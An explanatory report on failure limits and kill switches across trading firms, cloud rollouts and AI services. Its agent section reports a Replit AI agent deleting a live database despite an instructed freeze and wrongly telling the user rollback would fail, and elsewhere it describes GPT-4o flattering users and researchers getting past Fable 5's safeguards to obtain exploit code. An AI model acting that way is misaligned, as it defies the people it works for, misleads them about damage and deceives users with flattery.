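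The study measured innovation, and moderate slack may not be best for other outcomes. *Organizational slack*, which covers 529 Taiwanese technology companies from 1997 to 2005, found a U-shaped link between slack and performance, in which companies with moderate slack did worst. Slack in an automated system is there to absorb failures, and neither study measured how well an organisation does that. The consequences of delay and failure in a particular system are a better guide to the right amount of slack than a general rule about moderation.

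An organisation that works out the right amount of slack may still find it hard to keep. Suppose a company spends 2 percent of its revenue each year on spare capacity, which prevents a failure that would cost 30 percent of revenue and has a one-in-ten chance of happening each year. The slack is worth buying because it prevents an average loss of 3 percent of revenue a year. But a rival without it earns more in nine years out of ten, and has a 59 percent chance of going five years without a failure. By then the rival may have cut prices and taken customers, or its managers may have been promoted for efficiency. The pressure to cut slack is stronger when customers bear part of the loss, because the rival saves the whole cost of the slack and pays for only some of the damage.

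Competitors in a race have another reason to cut slack, because being slightly faster may win the whole prize. An exchange or company that slows down alone can lose business. NYSE American copied IEX's delay in 2017 and dropped it two years later, although IEX has kept its own. A rule that applies to everyone removes this disadvantage, and a default reduces it. Dependabot now waits three days by default, so projects that want new releases sooner have to change the setting, whereas previously projects that wanted to wait had to change it.

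## Runaway orders at trading firms

An exchange can halt a share whose price is moving wildly, but only the firm that sends the orders knows how many it meant to send. Regulators therefore require trading firms to use pre-trade limits, which are automatic checks that reject an order before it reaches the market if its price or size is implausible or if it would expose the firm to too large a loss. Regulators' accounts of failures at Knight Capital in 2012 and Citigroup in 2022 are detailed enough to work out which limits would have helped, and roughly how much ordinary business they would have blocked.

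### Knight Capital, 1 August 2012

Knight, a broker, handled about 10 percent of trading in listed American shares. The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) traces its failure to a router called SMARS, which took a customer's order (the parent) and sent it to the markets as one or more smaller orders (the children). Knight had written new SMARS code for a New York Stock Exchange programme due to start on 1 August.

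The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, a function that Knight had stopped using in 2003 but had never deleted. Power Peg sent child orders until a counter showed that the parent order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the program and did not retest Power Peg, which could no longer stop by itself after the change. To switch on the new function, the programmers reused the flag that had once started Power Peg. Knight installed the new code on a few servers at a time from 27 July, but a technician missed one of the eight and nobody checked the work, so the flag still started Power Peg on that server.

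The first signs came at 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, when pre-market orders began to trigger automatic emails with the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight's staff received 97 of these emails before the market opened at 9:30. Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them.

At 9:30 the eighth server began sending child orders continuously. In about 45 minutes, 212 small customer orders led to more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares in some stocks and short positions of about $3.15 billion in others. In 37 of the stocks, Knight's trades made up more than half of the volume while the price moved by more than 10 percent.

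Senior staff noticed at the opening that a large position was building up in an account for trades that Knight's systems could not match to a customer's order. The account held positions from several sources, so the staff could not quickly tell where the positions came from. Their monitoring program sent no alerts, did not display the limits and fell behind when trading was heavy.

Knight had no procedure for such an incident, so its technicians looked for the cause while SMARS kept trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which is often a sensible first step. But that code was the only thing keeping the flag from starting Power Peg, so the old function then ran on those servers too. Knight lost more than $460 million.

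### What would have stopped Knight's orders

The loss averaged about 10 million dollars a minute. To limit it to 10 million, Knight would have had to detect the fault, decide and act within about a minute. People noticed something wrong almost at once, so most of the 45 minutes went to diagnosis and failed repairs. Disconnecting SMARS after five minutes would have cut the loss to roughly 50 million dollars, or less if the failed repair sped up the later losses. It would also have interrupted service to customers, but Knight could have done it without understanding the fault.

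Two checks could have caught the problem before any bad trade. The SEC thought a second technician's review of the installation, which would have taken little time, could have averted the failure. Treating the emails as alarms would have given Knight 89 minutes' warning, although staff would also have had to look into similar but harmless messages.

Once trading began, the fastest control would have been to compare the number of shares SMARS was trading with the number customers had ordered. On average, each of the 212 orders led to trades in about 1.9 million shares. This check could have stopped each one at the first child order that exceeded the customer's request. It would have blocked almost no ordinary business, because a router does not need to buy more shares than the customer wants. It might occasionally have delayed a replacement order until an exchange confirmed the previous one's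 cancellation.

A limit on total exposure would have triggered slightly later. The account for unmatched trades had a limit of 2 million dollars, but Knight had not connected that limit to anything that could block orders. The unwanted positions grew by an average of about 2.5 million dollars a second over the 45 minutes. At that rate they would have passed the limit within a second, and at an eighth of that rate, within seven seconds. However, a limit that tight might have stopped a large broker's trading whenever an ordinary backlog of unmatched trades built up.

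A limit for the whole firm would have tripped by mistake less often but acted more slowly. A 500 million dollar limit at Knight would have stopped the orders after about three and a half minutes, with a loss of roughly 35 million dollars if losses grew in proportion to positions. Knight already used automatic shutdowns for some of one trading group's strategies. It also kept the price of many orders within 9.5 percent of the best available quote, but this control did not apply to these 212 orders because they had arrived before the market opened.

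### Citigroup, 2 May 2022

The *Final Notice* (2024) from Britain's Financial Conduct Authority describes a typing error at Citigroup in London. A trader wanted to sell 58 million dollars of European shares to offset a client's trade. At 8:54 the trader typed 58 million into the field for units of a share index instead of the field for dollars. Each unit was worth about 7,700 dollars, so the system created a basket of 349 orders worth 444 billion dollars.

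The trader then checked a field that normally shows the basket's value. Its price feed was down and the system had substituted a price of minus one, so the field showed minus 58 million, the figure the trader expected. Other fields on the screen showed the true value. Because of missing data, the warning for baskets above 100 million dollars also displayed only a message that the value could not be found.

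That warning was one of 711 that appeared at 8:56 in a window showing 18 lines at a time. According to the *Final Notice* (2024) from the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, 65 of them reported hard limits, which a trader cannot override. The others reported soft limits, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. A trader on the same desk had closed a similar window in November 2020 and missed a real problem. That trader said the window appeared often because of data and price-limit issues, so people had learned to expect it when nothing was wrong.

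A final window showed the correct total for the remaining orders, 196 billion dollars, and the trader clicked "OK". The orders went to an algorithm that would execute them in slices over the rest of the day, following the usual pattern of trading volume. Selling began at 8:56:40.

| Layer | Orders stopped | Value stopped | Value remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard limits on single orders | 58 | $248 billion | $196 billion |
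| Soft warnings and final confirmation | 0 | 0 | $196 billion |
| Checks for missing data and closed markets | 7 | $7 billion | $189 billion |
| Automatic suspensions during selling | 242 | $163 billion | $26 billion |
| Manual cancellation | 42 | $24.6 billion | $1.4 billion, already sold |

Human monitoring did not stop any of the orders. The algorithm produced 284 alerts about oversized orders within six seconds, but the team that normally watched for them was on leave. The team covering for it was answering clients' questions about the falling market and calling other desks to find the cause. Another team's software had filtered out 226 of 234 alerts about suspended orders. That team emailed about the problem at 9:31, twenty minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket.

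The trader found the mistake at 9:07 while checking the desk's risk figures for another reason, and cancelled the order at 9:10:30 after several attempts. By then the selling had lasted nearly 14 minutes. Detecting the mistake took more than ten of those minutes, and deciding and acting took about three and a half.

The cancellation stopped Citigroup from mistakenly selling tens of billions of dollars of shares and limited the loss to 48 million dollars. But an index of continental European shares had fallen just over 4 percent within the first five minutes. The FCA says only that the fall coincided with the sales. If the sales caused much of it, the cancellation came too late to protect other investors.

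Slicing gave the trader time, but it was a poor substitute for a rate limit because a larger order produces larger slices. Citigroup sold about 100 million dollars of shares a minute. A fixed cap of 10 million a minute would have held the sales to about 140 million dollars without slowing the intended basket, which was supposed to take most of the day. But a genuine basket worth a billion dollars would have needed at least 100 minutes under that cap.

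### What tighter limits would have blocked

A hard limit on the value of the whole basket would have stopped the Citigroup error soonest. The New York desk had had one since 2013, set at $4 billion by the time of the error. The FCA concluded that such a limit would have cancelled every order before any reached the selling algorithm. It would rarely have interfered with ordinary trading, since $4 billion is about 70 times the size of the intended basket. Citigroup added the limit in London eleven days after the error. To be reliable, the limit also has to reject any basket whose value the system cannot calculate.

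The existing limit of 2 billion dollars on single orders was too loose. The typing error had multiplied every order by about 7,700, so the limit caught only intended orders of more than about 260,000 dollars. Citigroup later lowered it to 250 million dollars, which would have caught all intended orders above about 33,000 dollars. The new limit is still about 1,500 times the average order in the intended basket, so it should seldom interfere with legitimate orders.

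Another possible limit compares an order's size with the stock's average daily volume, the number of shares that usually change hands in a day. Citigroup already blocked orders that bypassed its selling algorithms if they exceeded 95 percent of that volume. The FCA found that the same limit would have stopped the whole erroneous basket, but it would sometimes stop genuine business too. The PRA describes a client who in May 2018 wanted to move a holding equal to 1.5 times the stock's average daily volume from another bank.

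The 2018 transfer also shows how a limit can cause a loss. Citigroup had to buy and sell the same number of shares at the closing price, but the exchange capped single orders at 20 million euros and rejected both orders. Staff split the buy order and entered orders for 2 million shares in the closing auction, but they noticed the rejected sell order only after the auction ended. The unmatched purchase pushed up the price, and Citigroup lost 2.7 million dollars. Each order was safe only if the other also went through, so the system should have accepted or rejected them together.

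Removing a seemingly redundant limit can be dangerous too. In January 2021, Citigroup's technicians switched off some checks in its order router because another system already performed them. A software bug also disabled the router's separate checks on duplicate orders, volume and price. In May the router began repeating one client's order about 600 times a second. The exchange noticed at 14:27, and Citigroup's staff had cancelled the parent order by 14:45, after the router had sent 1,066,493 child orders. At a steady rate, the router would have been repeating the order for nearly twelve minutes before the exchange noticed. Citigroup's own monitoring relied on alerts from a check that the bug had disabled, so the bug stopped those alerts as well.

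### The duties that apply now

American brokers must follow Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in November 2010. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) describes a hypothetical failure that resembles Knight's. A faulty algorithm sends 1,000 orders a second, each for 300 shares at 20 dollars. If detection takes two minutes, the algorithm will already have sent 120,000 orders worth 720 million dollars.

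The rule therefore requires automatic controls that reject bad orders before they reach the market. These controls must enforce preset credit or capital limits for each customer and for the firm, and block orders that appear to be duplicates or have implausible prices or sizes. The broker chooses the thresholds and must keep control of the system. Its chief executive must certify compliance every year.

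Firms have to count all the orders they enter toward their exposure limits, including those that never lead to a trade. Several firms objected that this would overstate their exposure and make it harder for others to trade, because some strategies enter many orders and fill few. The SEC let firms discount unfilled orders using a tested model. A poor discount could weaken the limit during a malfunction, when far more orders than usual may be filled. Another firm warned that a check for duplicates would reject genuine repeat orders, and the SEC allowed brokers to adjust the check to each customer's habits.

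Simple limits can also leave capacity unused. If a broker divides a customer's million-dollar limit equally among five exchanges, it has to reject a $300,000 order on one exchange even if the customer has used none of the limit on the others. A shared running total avoids this but has to be fast enough to keep up with orders on all five.

Knight failed after the market access rule had taken effect. Knight's staff had reviewed the firm's controls and concluded that they complied with the rule, but had not considered a fault inside SMARS. Knight agreed to pay $12 million to settle the case, which the SEC (2013) described as its first enforcement action under the rule.

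In the European Union, a technical standard called RTS 6 requires similar limits on price, order size, the number of messages and how often an algorithm may repeat a trade. Britain has kept the standard since leaving the EU. RTS 6 also requires kill functionality, which lets a firm immediately cancel all orders that have not yet led to trades. It cannot reverse completed trades, so even a quick stop would have left Knight with shares to sell and short positions to buy back.

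### What supervisors have found since

The 2022 flash crash in Nordic markets prompted ESMA, the EU's markets regulator, to coordinate a review of pre-trade limits in 2024. ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026) reports that most firms use such limits, but that their practices often differ and are "not always robust". Under its non-binding guidance, firms should check the running total of child orders against the parent order, which would have caught Knight's fault. Soft warnings should require active input to clear, such as entering the order again, which would have made Citigroup's 711 warnings harder to dismiss. ESMA also recommends that firms consider new tests after any change to limits or kill-switch logic.

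In Britain, the FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) found adequate pre-trade limits at all ten firms it examined, which trade with their own money. At some firms, it was unclear who was responsible for the limits, or compliance staff barely understood them. Some tested their algorithms against too few market scenarios. Firms released new algorithms cautiously, and some began with small pilot trades. The FCA's *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025) adds that the regulator required formal attestations from two firms to make sure they improved.

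These findings are moderately reassuring, but the FCA relied on firms' own assessments, supporting documents, data and meetings. It did not publish how quickly any firm's kill functionality works. Citigroup also had plenty of documents, but its internal auditors warned in August 2020 that nobody was checking whether traders had good reason to override soft limits. In November that year, they judged that only 61 percent of the controls they tested in the business responsible for the 2022 error were effective. The PRA also faulted Citigroup for testing its systems one at a time, without following an erroneous order through all of them.

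### Errors that limits stopped

Enforcement cases, like accident reports, seldom record failures that a safeguard prevented. With a hard limit on basket size at Citigroup's London desk, the public would probably never have heard of the typing error. Regulators also tend to publish cases against firms with unusually weak controls, so these two failures cannot show how often limits work at an ordinary firm or how often they reject genuine orders.

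Firms could measure both how many errors a limit catches and how many genuine orders it delays. ESMA expects them to count how often each limit triggers, but that count mixes errors with genuine orders, so a firm would also need to record what happened to each rejected order. Suppose a limit rejects 1,000 orders in a year, and traders correct or abandon 50 of them and get the other 950 approved unchanged. The limit probably caught about 50 errors and delayed 950 genuine orders. The firm could then compare the losses avoided with the cost of the delays and decide whether to loosen the limit.

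## Faulty updates and staged rollouts

Knight Capital's gradual installation gave no protection, because the faulty function did not run until orders carrying the old flag arrived. Several of the largest recent software outages began similarly. An operator released new code gradually, but a fault in it had no effect until data or a setting reached every machine at once and triggered it.

### Code in stages, data all at once

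The security company CrowdStrike sends two kinds of update to the Windows computers it protects. According to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024), new versions of its program went first to its own staff and then to early adopters, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. The second kind, files describing suspicious behaviour that help the program recognise new attacks, did not go out in stages.

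At 04:09 UTC on 19 July 2024, CrowdStrike released a behaviour file that crashed Windows. The company withdrew the file 78 minutes later. TechTarget's *CrowdStrike* gives Microsoft's estimate that the file affected about 8.5 million machines, less than 1 percent of all Windows devices.

CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to a mismatch between the 21 fields in the file's format and the 20 values that the program supplied. In tests and in earlier files, the 21st field accepted anything, so the program never tried to read the missing value. The July file was the first to require a particular value there, which made the program read past the end of its list and crash Windows. CrowdStrike had released four earlier files of this type without trouble, but because none of them used the 21st field, they gave no evidence about whether it worked.

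Google's outage of 12 June 2025 followed the same course. Ventrata's *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025) reprints Google's report to its customers. On 29 May, Google added code to the service that checks requests against customers' quotas, and released it region by region. The faulty code ran only when the service read a certain kind of policy, and no such policy existed yet. Two weeks later, somebody entered one with blank fields. Google's database copied it worldwide within seconds, and the quota service crashed in every region.

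The new code came with an off switch. Engineers started working on the problem within two minutes and found the cause within ten. They took another 15 minutes to prepare the switch and 15 more to apply it everywhere. Google thinks it would have caught the fault in testing if it had put the new code behind a setting that turns it on one region at a time.

A data file for a machine-learning model that detects bots triggered an outage at Cloudflare in November 2025. The company generates a new file every five minutes and sends it to its whole network. After a change to database permissions, the file contained duplicate entries and exceeded a limit of 200 features, set to save memory. The software that read it crashed. If the software had rejected the file and kept the old one, bot detection would have been slightly out of date, but websites would have stayed up.

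Automatic tests caught the November fault within three minutes, but staff took almost three hours more to stop the bad files (Cloudflare, 2025). Only part of the database had the new permissions at first, so good and bad files alternated and the network kept recovering and failing again. Staff suspected an attack, especially when Cloudflare's status page, which runs on another company's systems, went down by coincidence.

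### A kill switch on an untried rule

Cloudflare's outage of 5 December 2025 followed the use of a kill switch on a type of rule where the company had never tried it. Staff were gradually releasing a change to protect customers from a newly disclosed security flaw when they noticed that an internal testing tool could not handle the change (Cloudflare, 2025). The tool had no effect on customers, so they turned it off with the kill switch, whose settings reach every server within seconds.

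The staff followed the standard procedure, which had worked several times before. This time they were disabling an "execute" rule, which runs another set of rules. The kill switch correctly skipped the rule, but later code looked for the rule's results and failed because there were none. That bug had been in the software for years. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on the Dec 5 Cloudflare outage* (2025) classifies the incident as harm from a system designed to improve reliability. Operators can reduce this risk by testing a kill switch on a few servers before an emergency, using every type of rule it may have to stop.

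The staged rollout revealed a minor problem before the change had spread. The harm came from fixing that problem through a faster channel with no stages.

### Where the time went

For each outage, the table lists the parts of the response time and then the recovery. It includes a third Cloudflare outage, in February 2026, when a cleanup program withdrew customers' internet addresses.

| Outage | Spread | Detection | Decision and action | Recovery after the stop |
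|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrowdStrike, July 2024 | within 78 minutes | not published | 78 minutes, including detection | about 10 days for 99% of machines |
| Google, June 2025 | seconds | within 2 minutes | about 38 minutes | about 2 hours in the largest region |
| Cloudflare, November 2025 | minutes | 3 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes | 2 hours 42 minutes |
| Cloudflare, December 2025 | 1 minute | 3 minutes | 21 minutes | 1 minute |
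| Cloudflare, February 2026 | a quarter of the addresses in 50 minutes | 17 minutes | 33 minutes | 4 hours 17 minutes |

In December, the faulty setting had reached every server two minutes before the alarm. A stop triggered by that alarm could not have prevented the outage, although an immediate decision would have shortened it from 25 minutes to about four. Faster decisions would have helped operators more than faster alarms. Cloudflare admits in *Code Orange* (2025) that in both 2025 outages its own security controls kept staff from the tools they needed. It has since created backup access to 18 key services and rehearsed its use with more than 200 staff.

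Recovery took longest where systems stayed broken after the fault was removed. CrowdStrike's withdrawal of the file protected machines that had not yet received it, but many that already had it kept crashing on startup and needed repair by hand. At Google, the quota servers restarted at the same time and overloaded the database they depended on, much as retries do in a metastable failure, so engineers had to slow the restarts. Google posted its first public notice about an hour after the crashes began, because the outage had also disabled the system for posting notices.

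### Faults that pass every stage

These cases are a strong argument for staging data and settings as well as code, but a staged rollout catches only faults that appear before the last stage ends. Microsoft was already rolling out customers' settings in stages in Azure Front Door, its service for delivering websites, when the service had an outage that lasted nearly nine hours, according to InfoQ (2025).

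*Azure Front Door* (Tiwari, Srivastava and Chawla, 2025) explains how the bad settings got through on 29 October 2025. Each server loaded them and reported that it was healthy, so the rollout continued. The crash came later, when the servers cleaned up the old settings in the background. By then the rollout had finished, and the system had saved the bad settings as the "last known good" version, which it uses for automatic rollback. Reloading the settings after the crash took about four and a half hours.

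Microsoft now makes the servers finish processing before they report success, and says this reveals such faults within ten seconds at each stage. It has also made going back to any earlier version easier, and it runs some critical services on a separate set of servers whose settings are a day old. The delay gives people time to notice a fault that the automatic checks missed.

Some faults take both time and heavy traffic to appear. Spiker (2026) reports in *Microsoft Explains 'Cascading Failure' That Caused Global Outlook Outage* that Microsoft began releasing a change to a network gateway in July 2026, and that it ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble. On 12 November, nearly 14 percent of the gateway's capacity was out of service for another reason, and Teams traffic had recently moved onto it. At the midday peak in the United States, the hidden fault made requests surge,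 and servers began to fail.

Losing 14 percent of the servers raises the load on the rest by about 16 percent, which Microsoft had enough spare capacity to absorb. But as each server failed, its load moved to the others, and eventually more than 80 percent had stopped responding. Even normal traffic would then give each remaining server more than five times its usual load.

The fault was too old for Microsoft's normal rollback, and waiting traffic overwhelmed the servers as soon as they restarted. Engineers had to take large groups of servers out of service, repair them and return them gradually. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Microsoft's partners put the outage at over 24 hours. A longer rollout would probably not have helped unless it included a test at peak load with some servers offline. Microsoft's laboratory tests had used less powerful machines,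 on which the fault was milder.

Rollbacks can also need to be staged. During an Azure incident on 30 September 2026, engineers linked the problem at 23:55 UTC to an earlier performance change. Microsoft's *Azure status history* (2026) records that the rollback began 80 minutes later in one region, where staff checked the results before continuing. Staging a rollback prolongs the outage in other regions, but it limits the damage if the rollback makes things worse, as it did at Knight.

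Cloudflare's outage in February 2026 came from its own effort to make changes safer. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) describes a new program that was supposed to remove blocks of internet addresses awaiting deletion. The program sent its query with a blank value, and the server returned every block that customers had brought to Cloudflare. The program then began deleting them one after another.

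The faulty Cloudflare process withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks of customers' addresses before an engineer stopped it. At that average rate, withdrawing them all would have taken more than three hours, so the engineer had time to save about three quarters of them. But no automatic check compared the number of deletions with what was normal, so the protection depended entirely on people noticing in time. Cloudflare has promised a circuit breaker that stops changes that are too fast or too broad. It can work without identifying the bug, because deleting hundreds of customers' addresses in an hour is suspicious whatever the cause.

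### What it costs to stage a security update

Operators send security data quickly because attackers change their methods quickly. A staged rollout leaves most customers without the new protection for a while. For Azure Front Door, Microsoft takes two to three weeks to release new code and waits more than 12 hours while releasing data such as attack signatures. Customers' own settings used to spread worldwide in five to ten minutes. After the October outage, Microsoft slowed this to about 45 minutes, so a customer who wants to block an attacker now waits longer.

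Whether the delay is worthwhile depends on how often updates are faulty. Suppose a security company protects 8.5 million machines, and a new attack breaks into one in 100,000 unprotected machines every hour, or 85 an hour if none has the update. The company sends the update to 1 percent of machines at once, then expands the rollout to 10 percent after one hour, 50 percent after two and all of them after three. The average machine waits about 2.4 hours, and attackers break into about 200 machines before the update reaches them.

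An immediate release with a fault like CrowdStrike's would crash all 8.5 million machines, whereas a staged release would crash only the 85,000 in the first stage. If a break-in is as bad as a crash, staging is worthwhile when more than about one update in 40,000 has such a fault. If a break-in is a hundred times as bad, the threshold is about one in 400. The company can also use shorter stages. With ten minutes between them, attackers would break into only about 34 machines, and ten minutes should be enough to notice a file that crashes computers soon after it arrives.

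Most of the faulty changes were not urgent. CrowdStrike's file was meant to collect information about possible new attack techniques, Google's policy concerned quotas, and Cloudflare's December setting turned off an internal tool. They spread quickly because each operator had built a fast channel and used it for everything. Cloudflare concluded that instant worldwide changes are useful in many cases but "rarely necessary". An operator could reserve the fast channel for emergencies and make staff justify each use, though someone would still have to decide what counts as an emergency.

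CrowdStrike now releases behaviour files to successively larger groups, waiting after each one, and lets customers decide when and where to install them. Cloudflare reported in spring 2026 that it had built a system for releasing settings in stages, with automatic rollback. For some services, changes reach free customers first. If new data is unreadable, its servers keep using the old data. The company expects a repeat of the November fault to now affect only a small percentage of traffic, which is plausible but is its own prediction.

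Microsoft has tried to recover some of the lost speed by adding a test process to every Azure Front Door server. Microsoft says this process tries each change in isolation before the live software receives it. If a change crashes the test process, customers notice nothing. But because the process carries no customer traffic, it would probably miss a fault that appears only under heavy load.

### When an update makes answers worse

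AI services also have ordinary outages. On 27 February 2026, a configuration change to a safety filter shared by all of Google's Gemini models caused errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2026). Error counts rise immediately during an outage like this, but not when an update only makes a model's answers worse.

During Cloudflare's November outage, servers running an older version of its software did not crash, but they gave every visitor a bot score of zero. Websites that used the score to block bots would have turned away many real people, without producing the errors that engineers were watching for.

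A larger case occurred in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, endorsed bad ideas and encouraged anger and impulsive decisions. OpenAI began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday the company knew something was wrong. Staff changed the model's system prompt late that night, which quickly reduced the problem. On Monday they began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

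OpenAI had tested the update. According to its review, published on 2 May 2025, the standard evaluations looked good and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no evaluation that measured flattery. It released the update on the basis of the evaluations and the user trial, and later called this the wrong decision.

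A larger trial group might have made the mistake more likely. People tend to approve of a model that agrees with them, so the fault raised user ratings, and more users would have given OpenAI a more precise measurement of those misleading ratings. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, and thought this had weakened the training that limited flattery. A company that trains a model on user approval therefore needs another way to judge whether the model is good.

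### Faults hidden in the average

In August and September 2025, Anthropic's tests barely detected three overlapping bugs, which the company described in an account published on 17 September. One bug sent some requests for its model Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for much longer inputs. From 5 August, it affected 0.8 percent of the model's requests. On 29 August, a routine change to how Anthropic spread its traffic made the bug much more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16 percent of requests to the model.

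Another bug occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, or obvious mistakes into code. A third came from a fault in the compiler, the software that translates programs for Anthropic's chips, and sometimes left the most likely next word out of the model's choices. Anthropic had run benchmarks and released changes to small groups first, but its evaluations missed the problems users were reporting. Anthropic said this was partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. Privacy rules also limited engineers' access to the conversations in which users had noticed a problem.

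An average can hide such a fault. Suppose, using invented success rates, that a model normally completes 70 percent of test tasks but only 50 percent when a request goes to the wrong server. If 0.8 percent of requests are misrouted, the overall success rate falls by 0.16 percentage points. With the same error rates as in the earlier rollout calculation, detecting that drop would take about 1.6 million tasks. If 16 percent of requests were misrouted, it would take about 4,000.

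If engineers instead tested each type of server separately, about 106 tasks on the wrong type would be enough. Mixing the affected users' results with everyone else's makes a large fault look small. At Anthropic, after one of a user's requests went to the wrong server, later ones were likely to go there too, so some people had persistent trouble while others saw none. Their reports seemed to contradict each other, which made them easier to dismiss as ordinary variation.

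Anthropic had a similar experience with its programming agent, Claude Code. In April 2026 it traced complaints about quality to three changes. First, it had lowered the default amount of reasoning to make answers faster, which it reversed after users objected. Second, a bug kept deleting the agent's earlier reasoning, which made it forgetful and repetitive. Third, an instruction to write more briefly hurt its coding. That instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, and the problem appeared only when Anthropic ran a broader set of evaluations, one of which showed a 3 percent drop.

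| Change | Began | Fix or rollback began | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattery in GPT-4o | 24 April 2025 | 28 April 2025 | 4 |
| Requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 30 |
| Stray characters in answers | 25 August 2025 | 2 September 2025 | 8 |
| Compiler fault (Claude Haiku 3.5) | 25 August 2025 | 4 September 2025 | 10 |
| Less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | 7 April 2026 | 34 |
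| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April 2026 | 15 |
| Instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | 20 April 2026 | 4 |

The cloud operators that published detection times noticed their outages within 17 minutes, while these faults lasted from four days to about a month. The comparison is rough, because the longer periods include the time taken to find a cause and prepare a fix, and the change in default reasoning was partly a matter of taste. Still, a trial stage of a few hours is long enough to reveal a crash but would have caught few of these faults with the tests the companies were using.

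After the 2025 bugs, Anthropic said it would run quality evaluations continuously on the live service, where they might reach a misconfigured server. In 2026 it promised longer trial periods and gradual releases for changes that might make the model less capable. OpenAI said it would add evaluations for flattery and let volunteers try some updates before release.

OpenAI also decided that concerns about a model's behaviour could block a release even when the measurements looked good. Under this rule, the testers who were uneasy in April 2025 would have had more influence. The rule will presumably delay some good updates, since testers can be wrong, but chatbot users can usually keep using the old model for another week with little harm.

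## Stops used on AI agents and models

A company can undo a bad chatbot update by restoring the old model. Stopping an AI agent is harder because it may have deleted files or logged in to somebody else's computer before anyone acts, and switching off the model doesn't undo those actions.

### A deleted database

Replit lets people build software by telling an AI agent what they want. In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, an investor who runs a community for software companies, was testing it on a new application. He had declared a freeze and told the agent to change nothing without permission, but on the ninth day it deleted the live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and almost as many companies.

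No alarm went off, but Lemkin found the loss and described it in public posts. The agent wrote that a rollback would not work, but Lemkin tried one and recovered the data. After a mistake like this, an operator should check the backups directly instead of asking the agent how bad the damage is.

A kill switch would not have helped, because the deletion took seconds. The freeze existed only as text in a conversation, and the agent still had permission to change the live database. Knight Capital made a similar mistake when it set a $2 million limit but never connected it to anything that could block an order.

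Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. Within days the company began giving applications separate development and live databases, so the agent tries its changes on test data first. Masad also promised a mode in which the agent can plan and discuss but cannot change anything.

Separate databases add a step whenever developers publish a change, and they keep the agent from repairing live data directly. In return, nobody has to judge within seconds whether a command is dangerous. The separation gives less protection when a change is published, because a change that works on ten test records may still wipe out a column of real ones. The backups therefore remain necessary.

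### A stop that reached every user

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released two versions of its strongest model. Claude Fable 5 was for the general public, and its classifiers passed requests about cybersecurity and some other subjects to a weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went to a small group of organisations that defend against cyberattacks. Three days later the company withdrew both versions for all users.

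Researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, got past Fable 5's safeguards and had the model point out software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code to exploit one. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), Amazon called government officials on the evening of Thursday 11 June to warn them. On Friday, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. An Anthropic source said the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company 90 minutes.

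The formal order arrived at 5:21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It barred all foreign nationals from both models, including those living in the United States and those employed by Anthropic. Users lost access by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and roughly a day after Amazon's first call.

Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it had to cut off Americans too. Airlock, the control system for groups of agents, could stop selectively only because it had kept a record of which agent read what. Anthropic had no such record of nationality and could not create one in an evening. Greenberg Traurig's client note, *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, advises companies to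 consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality. But collecting proof of nationality from millions of people would be expensive and intrusive, and most of it would probably never be used.

Better records might not have changed the outcome. Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick after reading the letter and realising it would force the models offline. Lutnick replied that this was the goal. If so, the government used a rule about foreigners to shut the models down for everyone, and it might have sent a broader order to a company that could identify its foreign users.

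Anthropic could also have tried to limit the stop to programming requests by sending them to an older model, which would have kept Fable 5 available for most other work. Its existing classifiers could not have done this reliably, because Amazon had found a way around them. A cruder filter that diverted anything containing computer code would have been harder to evade, but it would have blocked a lot of ordinary programming.

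### What the withdrawal prevented, and the slow return

The withdrawal probably didn't prevent much harm. Anthropic found that several weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same exploit code. Anyone who wanted that help could still get it elsewhere. Anthropic was defending its own product, but Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, told Axios that the response seemed out of proportion to Amazon's report, which she had read.

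The government also worried about a more general bypass. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were the same underlying model, so such a bypass might have given the public a tool that Anthropic itself considered too dangerous to release without safeguards. A source familiar with the government's thinking said Anthropic could have avoided the order by promptly fixing the problem or pausing access. A US official said federal testers had rejected Anthropic's first fixes as inadequate. However, nobody had shown that a general bypass existed, and the letter gave no details of the danger.

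Nobody had agreed beforehand on the conditions for restoring the models. Anthropic sent engineers to Washington, and officials from several agencies examined the changes. Some American organisations regained Mythos 5 after the government approved their access on 26 June. Fable 5 was restored worldwide on 1 July, after the public had been without it for almost nineteen days. Anthropic's other models had stayed online, so customers could continue with a weaker one, which made this stop far less harmful than a complete shutdown would have been.

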